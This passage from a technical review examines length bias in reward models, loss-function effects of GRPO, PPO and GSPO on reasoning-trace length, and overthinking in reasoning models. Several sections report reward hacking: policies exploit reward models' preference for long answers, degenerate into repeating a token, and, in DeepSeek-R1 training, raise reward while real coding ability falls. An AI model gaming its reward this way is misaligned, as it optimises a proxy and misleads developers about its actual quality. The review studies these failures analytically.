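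They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that scored only length and gave the highest reward for hitting a target. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as those trained with the learned reward. This counts against the reward models, but it doesn't prove that they measured only length, since different rewards can lead to similar win rates. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained only on length won 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% with an average of 141.

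The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, and the reward models trained on it exaggerated that preference. Of the datasets, WebGPT favoured longer responses least, but its reward model showed the strongest correlation between score and length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons and gave the two responses nearly equal scores. When a reward model predicted confidently, it usually chose the longer response, even when that was wrong. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn.

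Attempts to remove the length bias had mixed results. Balancing the comparisons so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones worked well on Stack, where the trained policy wrote shorter responses than the starting model and beat the standard version 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets.

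Later papers also describe length bias as widespread. *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a reward designed to reduce it, notes that wordy, well-formatted but less helpful responses can fool human evaluators as well as models. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Hu and colleagues (2025) that both reward models and preference datasets often favour longer responses. In the experiments on direct alignment, correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

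Singhal and colleagues studied answers of at most a few hundred tokens, without separate reasoning traces. A reward model that reads the trace could lengthen it in the same way, but they didn't test this.

### Repeated tokens and the KL penalty

A flawed reward model can also make text meaningless. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2022 case from Korbak and colleagues in which models learned to repeat the same token when a neural sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They exclude such cases from their analysis as reward hacking, because they are interested in unusual language that is still coherent. It is still drift in the broader sense, since expressing a positive sentiment doesn't require endless repetition. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that a model trained only to avoid toxic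 text may end up producing a single nonsensical but non-toxic sequence.

Fixing the reward model would not entirely solve this. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* points out that if one response has the highest reward, the best policy without a KL penalty is to write that response every time, even if the reward reflects human preferences perfectly. The paper lists studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent or less varied.

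The KL penalty was therefore meant both to keep the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model had learned to judge quality and to preserve the starting model's fluency and variety. The length-only experiment gives some evidence that it served the second purpose. Without the penalty, responses became longer, but the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely write, and so pushed the policy to add more descriptive text.

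There is less agreement on how well the penalty prevents overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping the run early. At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) is more favourable, finding that training Pythia models with a well-tuned KL penalty was stable. It compared the penalty with a bonus for varied output that uses no reference model. With the bonus alone, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL divergences that larger and smaller models reached without immediate collapse, so a KL divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

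### DeepSeek-R1's reward models

R1's second stage of reinforcement learning used verifiers for reasoning questions and two learned reward models for general requests that a program can't check, such as creative writing.

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and that the developers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar overall, which was sensible but had little effect on RLCD. During training, the developers had the helpfulness model score only the final summary that follows the trace, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

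The safety model scored both the trace and the summary to catch harmful content in either, so it directly influenced the wording of the trace. It was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. These training examples were at most 8,192 tokens long, but DeepSeek set no such limit on the responses the model scored, so some may have been longer than any it was trained on.

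The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek introduced the general questions and the preference rewards only in the last 400. The developers had found that longer training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In the run they show, the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. They attribute this to biases in the helpfulness model.

The decline occurred even though the helpfulness model was not given the reasoning and the recipe for this stage still included verifier rewards for code. It may have occurred because GRPO's advantage applies to the whole response, so a summary that the reward model scores highly also reinforces the trace before it, whether or not the reasoning was good. Hiding the trace prevents the reward model from scoring its wording directly, but the update still applies to the trace.

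The evidence is limited, however. DeepSeek doesn't report a comparison run with the same general questions and no helpfulness model, so the change in training questions may have caused some of the decline. It also doesn't say how the traces changed as performance fell. Restricting the preference rewards to 400 steps is equivalent to stopping early on Gao and colleagues' curve. The developers knew this was necessary only because they could compare the reward with a separate test of coding ability.

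## Why traces grow longer during training

Training with a learned reward model that gives long answers higher scores tends to make answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training with such a reward doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not score length, but traces often grow during training with verifiers too.

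There are two main explanations for why traces grow longer during training. Longer working may solve harder problems, in which case training selects for it. The loss function, the quantity each update is meant to reduce, may also favour length for reasons unrelated to solving problems. Both explanations can apply to the same run. Growth that the task requires isn't drift. Runaway length, meaning growth without a gain in accuracy, suggests a cause other than usefulness.

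### Longer working and harder problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the standard example of trace length and accuracy rising together. Most of its later gains came on hard problems, where longer reasoning should help most. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, its accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while its accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90% (*DeepSeek-R1*).

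When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and average length jumped. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer earns no reward for correctness, so the jump suggests that R1-Zero had been running out of room on some questions it could solve. But not every response that hits a limit is on its way to a correct answer. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites an observation by Luo and colleagues (2025) that most over-length responses were wrong or repeated themselves endlessly. The jump also doesn't show that R1-Zero needed all those tokens, since a more concise solution might have fitted under the old limit.

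DeepSeek also describes what the longer traces contained. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x* when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and reworked the steps. DeepSeek calls both this passage and the sudden rise in the use of "wait" late in training an "aha moment".

Length alone could account for much of the five- to seven-fold rise in reflective words, which makes the rise weaker evidence of a change in style. R1-Zero's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and a trace that becomes ten times as long in the same style will contain ten times as many uses of "check" and "but". Length can't so easily account for "wait", which went from almost absent to common.

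Base models also show self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. Its responses already contained "Aha", "wait" and attempts to verify the problem. One response about Pascal's triangle included "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reinforcement learning therefore made an existing behavior more common rather than creating it.

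That finding doesn't show whether reflection is useful. Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found that it reflected more often than the base model, but that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This comparison doesn't show whether reflection helps either, because a model probably reflects more on questions it finds hard, and would get more of those wrong anyway.

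### How GRPO's loss depends on length

The usual form of GRPO works token by token. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, each update tries to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

The first sum runs over the *G* responses in the group and the second over the tokens of each. *A*<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of response *i*, and |*o*<sub>i</sub>| is its length in tokens. The ratio ρ<sub>i,t</sub> is the probability of token *t* under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The loss is −*J*.

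The factor 1/|*o*<sub>i</sub>| is called length normalisation. It gives every response the same total weight, so each token in a long response counts for less. Suppose a group has two correct responses, of 200 and 800 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 400 and 1,600 tokens. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Ignoring the factor 1/*G*, which all four share, the weights are:

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
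|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Correct, long | 800 | +1 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong, short | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong, long | 1,600 | −1 | −0.000625 |

The GRPO update penalises each token of a 1,600-token wrong response only a quarter as much as each token of a 400-token one. It also reinforces each token of a 200-token correct response four times as strongly as each token of an 800-token one. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong.

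Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this argument looks only at the denominator, while the sum over tokens grows with length as well. They are right about the value of *J*. At the start of an update every ρ is 1, so each response contributes exactly its advantage, however long it is. But training follows the gradient of *J*, the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. For response *i*, that gradient is

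$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(*o*<sub>i</sub> | *q*) is the probability of the whole response to question *q*. Without length normalisation, the coefficient would be *A*<sub>i</sub>. GRPO therefore behaves as though a response's score were its advantage divided by its length. In the example this ranks the short correct response first, then the long correct one, then the long wrong one, with the short wrong one last. Liu and colleagues' conclusion survives the objection, and Fatemi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by a different route.

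The effect on average length depends on what fraction of responses are wrong. Suppose a round of updates makes correct responses 10 tokens shorter and wrong ones 10 tokens longer. The average then rises by 5 tokens if three-quarters of the responses are wrong, and falls by 5 if a quarter are.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so correct and wrong answers balance in the update even when most answers are wrong. Wrong answers still affect length more because there are more of them to lengthen. A group with no correct answer has no effect, so the pressure towards length should come mainly from questions that the model solves occasionally, and it should weaken or reverse as accuracy improves.

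### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Liu and colleagues tested this with a modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It replaces the division by response length with division by a constant, such as the maximum token count. It also does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, was trained on MATH questions with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, responses at first became longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Results were similar for a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining.

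In this experiment, the late growth in trace length under GRPO was runaway, and changing the loss function removed most of it without harming accuracy. The early growth happened under both algorithms, so length normalisation can't be its only cause. The longer reasoning may well have been helping at that stage.

The experiment changed two things at once, which makes the cause less certain. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by about 4 when one response in 16 is correct, but only by 2 when half are. Removing that division reduces the influence of very hard questions, which also have the most wrong answers, and this may explain some of the difference in length.

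Several teams had used PPO to replicate R1-Zero. PPO's objective has no length normalisation, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided the loss by response length. They suspect the practice came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because every sequence is packed to the same length. Replications that used this code therefore can't show that traces would have lengthened just as much under an unbiased loss.

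It is less clear how much of R1-Zero's growth the flaw explains. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* is written for whole responses and doesn't divide by length. R1-Zero's traces also kept growing as its accuracy improved, whereas length normalisation should favour shorter traces once most answers are correct. Unless most of the training questions stayed hard, something else must have contributed.

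### Learning from wrong answers

If the loss function is lengthening traces, wrong answers should grow more than correct ones. A small measurement in *R²PO* (2026) fits this prediction. After 100 steps of GRPO, a model's wrong answers to grade-school maths problems had grown from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while its correct answers stayed at 212.

A length gap between wrong and correct answers at a single point in training is much weaker evidence about why traces grow. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that wrong answers tend to be longer when GRPO trains Qwen3-1.7B-Base. But Fatemi and colleagues found the same gap in every model they measured, including some that weren't long-reasoning models. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Phi-4's correct answers averaged 529 tokens and its wrong answers averaged 1,107. Hard questions tend to produce answers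 that are both long and wrong, whatever the training method.

A more informative test is to leave the wrong responses out of training. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues in Kambhampati's group replaced GRPO with a simpler procedure that fine-tunes a model on its own responses. One version raised the probability of correct responses and lowered that of wrong ones, and another used only the correct responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

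When the model trained on both correct and wrong responses, its wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer, as they did under GRPO. When it trained only on correct responses, its wrong answers stayed about as long as its correct ones. So learning from wrong answers appears to have caused the growth. It also seems to have helped, since the model solved 66% of the puzzles after training on both kinds and 54% after training only on correct ones.

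Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to length normalisation combined with giving every token in a response the same advantage. Results from Mu and colleagues suggest that normalisation is only part of the cause. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on either only wrong responses or only correct ones, then tested each resulting model with a generous token limit and with a limit of 8,192 tokens. A model that writes longer traces should lose more accuracy under the lower limit.

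| | Loss on AIME 2024 | Loss on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, wrong responses only | 5.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Standard GRPO, correct responses only | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Without length bias, wrong responses only | 4.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Without length bias, correct responses only | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |

Training on wrong responses made the model more dependent on a long limit in both cases. Liu and colleagues' correction narrowed the gap by only a fifth to a third. Loss of accuracy measures length only indirectly, but the gap should have shrunk much further if normalisation were the whole explanation.

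Fatemi and colleagues describe a mechanism that doesn't depend on normalisation. A response normally ends with a stop token. When the answer is wrong, the update lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the stop token, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. A correct answer has the opposite effect. This mechanism is plausible, but the same update also changes the probability of every earlier token, so the change at the stop token doesn't prove that the whole response will get longer.

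### Negative rewards in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues' main argument concerns PPO under the common practice of giving a wrong answer a negative reward, such as −0.5, instead of zero.

PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. PPO then computes a token's advantage by adding up the later changes in that prediction, including the final difference between the actual reward and the last prediction. It multiplies the weight of each change by λ for every token of distance. With the usual λ of 0.95, the final difference has a weight of only 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 places before the end.

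These weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is 20, for any response of more than a hundred tokens or so. If the value network predicted a reward of 0 and the real reward was −0.5, the total penalty is about 20 × 0.5 = 10, however long the response was. PPO code then averages over the *T* tokens of the response, so the loss from this penalty is roughly

$$L \approx \frac{0.5}{(1-\lambda)\,T}$$

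This comes to 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For a correct answer with a positive reward, the sign is reversed, so a shorter answer has the lower loss.

The *T* in the denominator comes from the same averaging that Liu and colleagues found in the open-source code. Without this averaging, the penalty would be about 10 at any length. The two papers give conflicting descriptions of GRPO, but both attribute length growth largely to length normalisation.

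To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses grew longer during training, and the loss fell as they grew. Since no response succeeded, training can't have favored longer responses for solving the problems. This is good evidence that traces can lengthen even when the extra length doesn't improve accuracy, although a normal training set isn't limited to four problems the model can't solve. The effect should also fade if the value network learns to predict −0.5, because the final reward would then match the prediction.

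When GRPO was used on unsolvable problems, all the advantages were zero, so only the KL penalty could change the model. The shortest responses collapsed in length.

Setting λ to 1 removes the dependence on length from the formula. Fatemi and colleagues advise against it because errors in the value network's predictions then accumulate over the response and can make training slow or unstable. DeepSeek had the opposite experience in its comparison on MATH problems, where PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95 but nearly matched it when λ was 1.

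PPO's KL penalty may also limit response length. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses lose more reward. If the penalty coefficient β is 0.001 and each token adds 0.05 to the divergence, a 10,000-token response loses 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss separately, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this difference as a possible reason why PPO limits length more.

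### When traces get shorter

The loss function can also make traces too short. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a 2025 variant of GRPO, designed to make training more stable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It replaces GRPO's separate token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

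where π<sub>old</sub> is the policy that wrote the response. The exponent keeps responses of different lengths comparable, but it also puts 1/|*o*<sub>i</sub>| back into the gradient, so GSPO has the same length bias as GRPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They attribute this to clipping. GRPO clips single tokens, while GSPO clips whole responses and so discards far more text. Their settings also let a correct response's ratio rise by 0.25% before clipping, but let a wrong response's ratio fall by only 0.2%. Clipping therefore removes more wrong responses than correct ones, so correct responses dominate what remains, and length normalisation favours the short ones among them.

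Their correction, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the normalisation.

| | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Base** | | |
| Average tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct** | | |
| Average tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 76.7% | 83.6% |
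| AIME 2025 accuracy | 59.2% | 76.3% |

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO both remove length normalisation, but Dr. GRPO produced shorter traces than GRPO, while LUSPO produced longer traces than GSPO. This makes sense if the direction of the length bias depends on whether correct or wrong responses have more influence. LUSPO's extra length came with higher accuracy, so it wasn't runaway growth, and GSPO had probably been discouraging useful reasoning.

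The choice of questions can reverse the trend as well. Training with GSPO on ViRL39K, a mixture of science, chart and diagram questions, shortened the vision-language model's responses. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added the harder maths problems of DAPO-Math-17K, responses grew. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning those problems need. Length normalisation would have the same effect, since harder problems produce more wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't favour either explanation.

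DAPO, another revision of GRPO, replaces length normalisation with an average over all the tokens in a group, so every token has equal weight and longer responses count for more. In the four-response example, the wrong answers contain 2,000 tokens and the correct ones 1,000, so the wrong answers have twice the influence. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, regard this as a bias of its own. They propose averaging over the correct and wrong responses separately, then weighting each average by its number of responses. In four comparisons, neither GRPO's rule nor DAPO's was consistently more accurate, and the separate averages gave the highest final accuracy in three.

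DAPO's kind of averaging doesn't prevent very short answers. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it in five GRPO runs on MiniCPM5-2B-Base, each with a different sample of maths problems. The limit during training was 10,240 tokens, but the finished models' answers averaged between 652 and 2,264. The two models with the shortest answers (652 and 831 tokens) were also the least accurate, scoring 24.7% and 26.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 34.7% for the best of the five.

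The PayPal team also tried giving more credit to tokens where the model's two leading choices were close in probability. Answers became nearly three times as long on average, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points. Across all ten runs, models that wrote more scored higher. The team doesn't claim that length caused the improvement, since better training could have produced both. It also doesn't know why plain GRPO gave such short answers. Selection could be the reason, because if the base model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, even an unbiased update would favour short answers at first, including on problems that need longer working. The runs also lasted only 200 steps, and more training might have reversed the trend.

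*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports both extremes of response length. With plain GRPO, the model learned to answer questions about audio with hardly any reasoning, and its responses shrank almost to nothing. The paper's method adds other rewards and a length penalty. Without the penalty, responses grew until training became unstable, with no matching gain in correctness.

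## Overthinking: reasoning beyond what the problem needs

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping the answer. How much of it a trace contains depends on the problem and the model, so a long trace isn't necessarily wasteful. A model may need all of the 20,000 tokens it spends on an olympiad problem, but very few of the 900 it spends on "2 plus 3".

Overthinking is wasteful if the model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer and still ends with that answer, and harmful if it ends with a wrong one instead. Wasteful overthinking that arose during training is a clear case of drift, because the model could do equally well without the extra text.

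### Early measurements

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models (1,953% more). One response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, contained 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution took 39 tokens and was correct. In later ones, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals.

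Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of efficiency. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that the model needed to reach its first correct answer, or zero if it never reached one. For the response above, this is 39/901, or 4.3%. Process efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that belong to solutions using a new approach. The 13 solutions used seven different approaches, and the first solutions to use each one contain 323 tokens in total, so process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%.

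QwQ's average outcome efficiency was 41.9% on elementary-school word problems and 52.3% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, it averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the easiest problems (levels 1 and 2) and 3.0 on the hardest (levels 4 and 5), even though its responses to the hardest problems were longer.

Outcome efficiency is a harsh measure because it treats all checking after the first correct answer as waste, even though some checking is sensible when a model can't be certain its answer is right. In responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time, so later solutions were only occasionally needed. The measure also gives the same score whether the model keeps the correct answer or switches to a wrong one, so it can't distinguish wasteful overthinking from harmful overthinking.

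In January 2025, an overlapping group of researchers described what looks like the opposite problem, underthinking, in which a model drops a promising approach before working it through. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models' wrong responses to AIME 2024 problems used 225% more tokens than their correct ones and switched approach 418% more often. In one wrong response of 7,681 tokens, QwQ set out a workable approach in the first 411 tokens and then moved on to 24 others. The underthinking score is the share of a wrong response that comes after the first promising approach, here 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%.

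The comparison of token counts is weak evidence of underthinking, since the wrong responses may have come from harder questions. Wang and colleagues also report that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one promising approach, according to two models that were shown the correct answer and judged each approach. In a validation test, these models wrongly approved about 18% of the bad approaches. If such errors were independent, a response with ten bad approaches would have an 87% chance of having at least one wrongly approved. Errors on the same problem are probably correlated, which makes the real chance lower, but the 70% figure could still be much too high.

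Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening during generation. They made words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", less likely, and accuracy improved without retraining. This suggests that some of the switching hurt accuracy.

### Reasoning past the first correct answer

A trace can show both underthinking and harmful overthinking if the model abandons a good approach that had already produced the answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where the answer first became available. They let a model write a full trace, split it into steps at the line breaks, and made partial traces by cutting it off after each step. To each partial trace they added "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box, which forced the model to answer immediately. They counted harmful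 overthinking when a partial trace gave the right answer but the full trace gave a wrong one.

They tested two text-only models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| | Accuracy with no trace | Accuracy with full trace | Accuracy if stopped at first correct answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
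| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Qwen3's traces on AIME 2025 averaged 372 steps, but stopping at the first correct answer would have cut them to about 30.

No real system could reach the accuracies in the third column, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the right answer. These accuracies also count lucky guesses. With four options, five independent guesses include the right one 76% of the time, and a trace of over a hundred steps gives the model many chances to guess. But luck can't explain much of the AIME result, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues also found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11% in tests of vision-language models), which is the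 opposite of what guessing would produce. The effect seems real, but the 33% is a rough estimate because each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

In 4,842 harmful traces from vision-language models, faulty logic and misread images were the usual causes of these losses, and arithmetic slips caused few. One question was what would happen to a food web if the gulls disappeared. The model first answered, correctly, that krill would decrease, then changed its answer to herring, although in its own explanation the herring increased.

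Stopping early reduces wasteful overthinking more reliably than harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues tried ending a trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for five consecutive steps. The average trace fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some of the traces the rule cut short might have recovered.

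### When extra thinking pays

Many recent models can answer with or without a trace, which allows a more direct comparison. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 models on simple questions and found that the thinking models took five to twenty times as long, with little or no gain in accuracy. They also varied the difficulty. These are the results for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model they tested:

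| Task | Accuracy without / with trace | Words without / with trace |
|---|---|---|
| First-grade word problems | 97.4% / 100.0% | 47 / 320 |
| GSM8K (harder school problems) | 74.8% / 91.5% | 118 / 1,022 |
| Date arithmetic, easiest level | 95.9% / 99.4% | 71 / 261 |
| Date arithmetic, hardest level | 8.7% / 45.4% | 324 / 3,336 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only in a narrow middle range of difficulty, because easy tasks don't need it and the hardest tasks exceed what the model can do. Their results support the claim about easy tasks better than the claim about the hardest ones. The largest gain from thinking, 37 points, came on the hardest date problems, though most of the answers were still wrong.

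Under one proposed definition, overthinking begins when a further stretch of reasoning raises accuracy by less than a chosen threshold. This is fairer than counting every token after the first correct answer as overthinking, because a check counts as useful if it raises accuracy on average.

Models overthink in different ways. Qwen3-235B-A22B kept trying alternatives, and on date problems of medium difficulty its accuracy peaked early. Stopping it after eight stretches of reasoning gave 63% accuracy, compared with 53% for the full trace, though Zhang and colleagues chose that cutoff after seeing the results. Qwen3-32B, like most of the open models whose traces they analysed, approached its answer more steadily and then checked it repeatedly.

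Some of that checking was useful. Zhang and colleagues tried stopping each trace once the model had confirmed the same answer twice in a row, a rule that needs no answer key. This halved the traces of both models. The larger model scored 62%, still above its full-trace accuracy, but Qwen3-32B fell from 84% to 69%. Allowing a third check, which would look like a waste to a reader, brought Qwen3-32B back to 80%.

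### Agents that plan instead of acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li et al., 2025) uses the word for a different problem. It studies agents that fix real software bugs by running commands and reading the results, and defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback. An agent might plan at length without acting, send a string of commands without waiting for the first one's result, or give up because it predicts failure, which counts as overthinking even if the trace is short.

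Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3,908 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without being told whether the bug had been fixed. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. Longer reasoning was not the cause, at least for OpenAI's o1, which scored 2.77 on a low reasoning setting and 2.43 on a high one.

The score can be used to choose between attempts. Running o1 twice on the low setting and keeping the attempt with the lower score fixed 27.3% of the bugs, compared with 21.0% for a single attempt. One run on the high setting fixed 29.1% but cost $1,400, while the two low-setting runs cost $800 in total.

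Overthinking may not have caused the failures, since an agent whose commands keep failing has more reason to stop and plan, or to quit. When o1 used a built-in interface for calling tools instead of writing its commands as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05, which suggests that the awkward text interface caused much of the trouble. DeepSeek-R1 had about the same overthinking score as DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning on reasoning problems does not always produce overthinking.

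### Why an answer-only reward doesn't teach a model to stop

Suppose a model has an answer that is right with probability *q*. Another round of checking would correct a wrong answer with probability *c* and spoil a right one with probability *h*. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the extra round changes the expected reward by

$$(1-q)\,c - q\,h$$

The change doesn't depend on the number of tokens. With *q* at 0.95, *c* at 0.2 and *h* at 0.005, it is 0.01 − 0.00475, or about +0.005. The reward therefore favours a check that adds half a percentage point of accuracy, whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000. In wasteful overthinking, the check never changes the answer, so *c* and *h* are both zero and the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

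Harmful overthinking lowers the expected reward. If *h* is 0.02 in the same example, the change is 0.01 − 0.019 = −0.009, so training should discourage the extra round. But the signal is imprecise, because GRPO penalises the whole response, including the steps that first reached the right answer.

Very easy questions usually give GRPO no signal, because every response is correct. The model answers them with whatever habits it learned on hard questions, where a second or third attempt often helps. Length normalisation in the loss slightly favours short correct responses, but only on questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

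This explains how overthinking can survive training, but the studies above don't show how much of it training creates, because they tested finished models and did not follow one through a training run. Some overthinking probably comes from the base model, since DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced second-guessing text before any reinforcement learning.

### Length penalties

The obvious remedy is to include length in the reward. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this for its 2025 model Kimi k1.5 by comparing each response with the others in its group. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out the formula. If the shortest response in the group has *n*<sub>min</sub> tokens and the longest has *n*<sub>max</sub>, a response of |*o*<sub>i</sub>| tokens gets a length score of

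$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{|o_i| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

The shortest response has a length score of 0.5 and the longest has −0.5. A correct response gets a reward of 1 plus a weight *w* times its length score. A wrong response gets *w* times its length score if that score is negative and 0 otherwise, so it gains no reward for being short.

For example, suppose two correct responses have 200 and 800 tokens, two wrong ones have 400 and 1,600, and *w* is 0.2. The lengths span 1,400 tokens, and the 800-token response is 600 tokens longer than the shortest. Its length score is therefore 0.5 − 600/1,400, or about 0.07, and its reward is 1 + 0.2 × 0.07, or about 1.01.

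| Response | Tokens | Length score | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | 0.50 | 1.10 | +1.07 |
| Correct, long | 800 | 0.07 | 1.01 | +0.92 |
| Wrong, short | 400 | 0.36, counted as 0 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Wrong, long | 1,600 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −1.09 |

Without the penalty the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, so here it makes only a modest difference.

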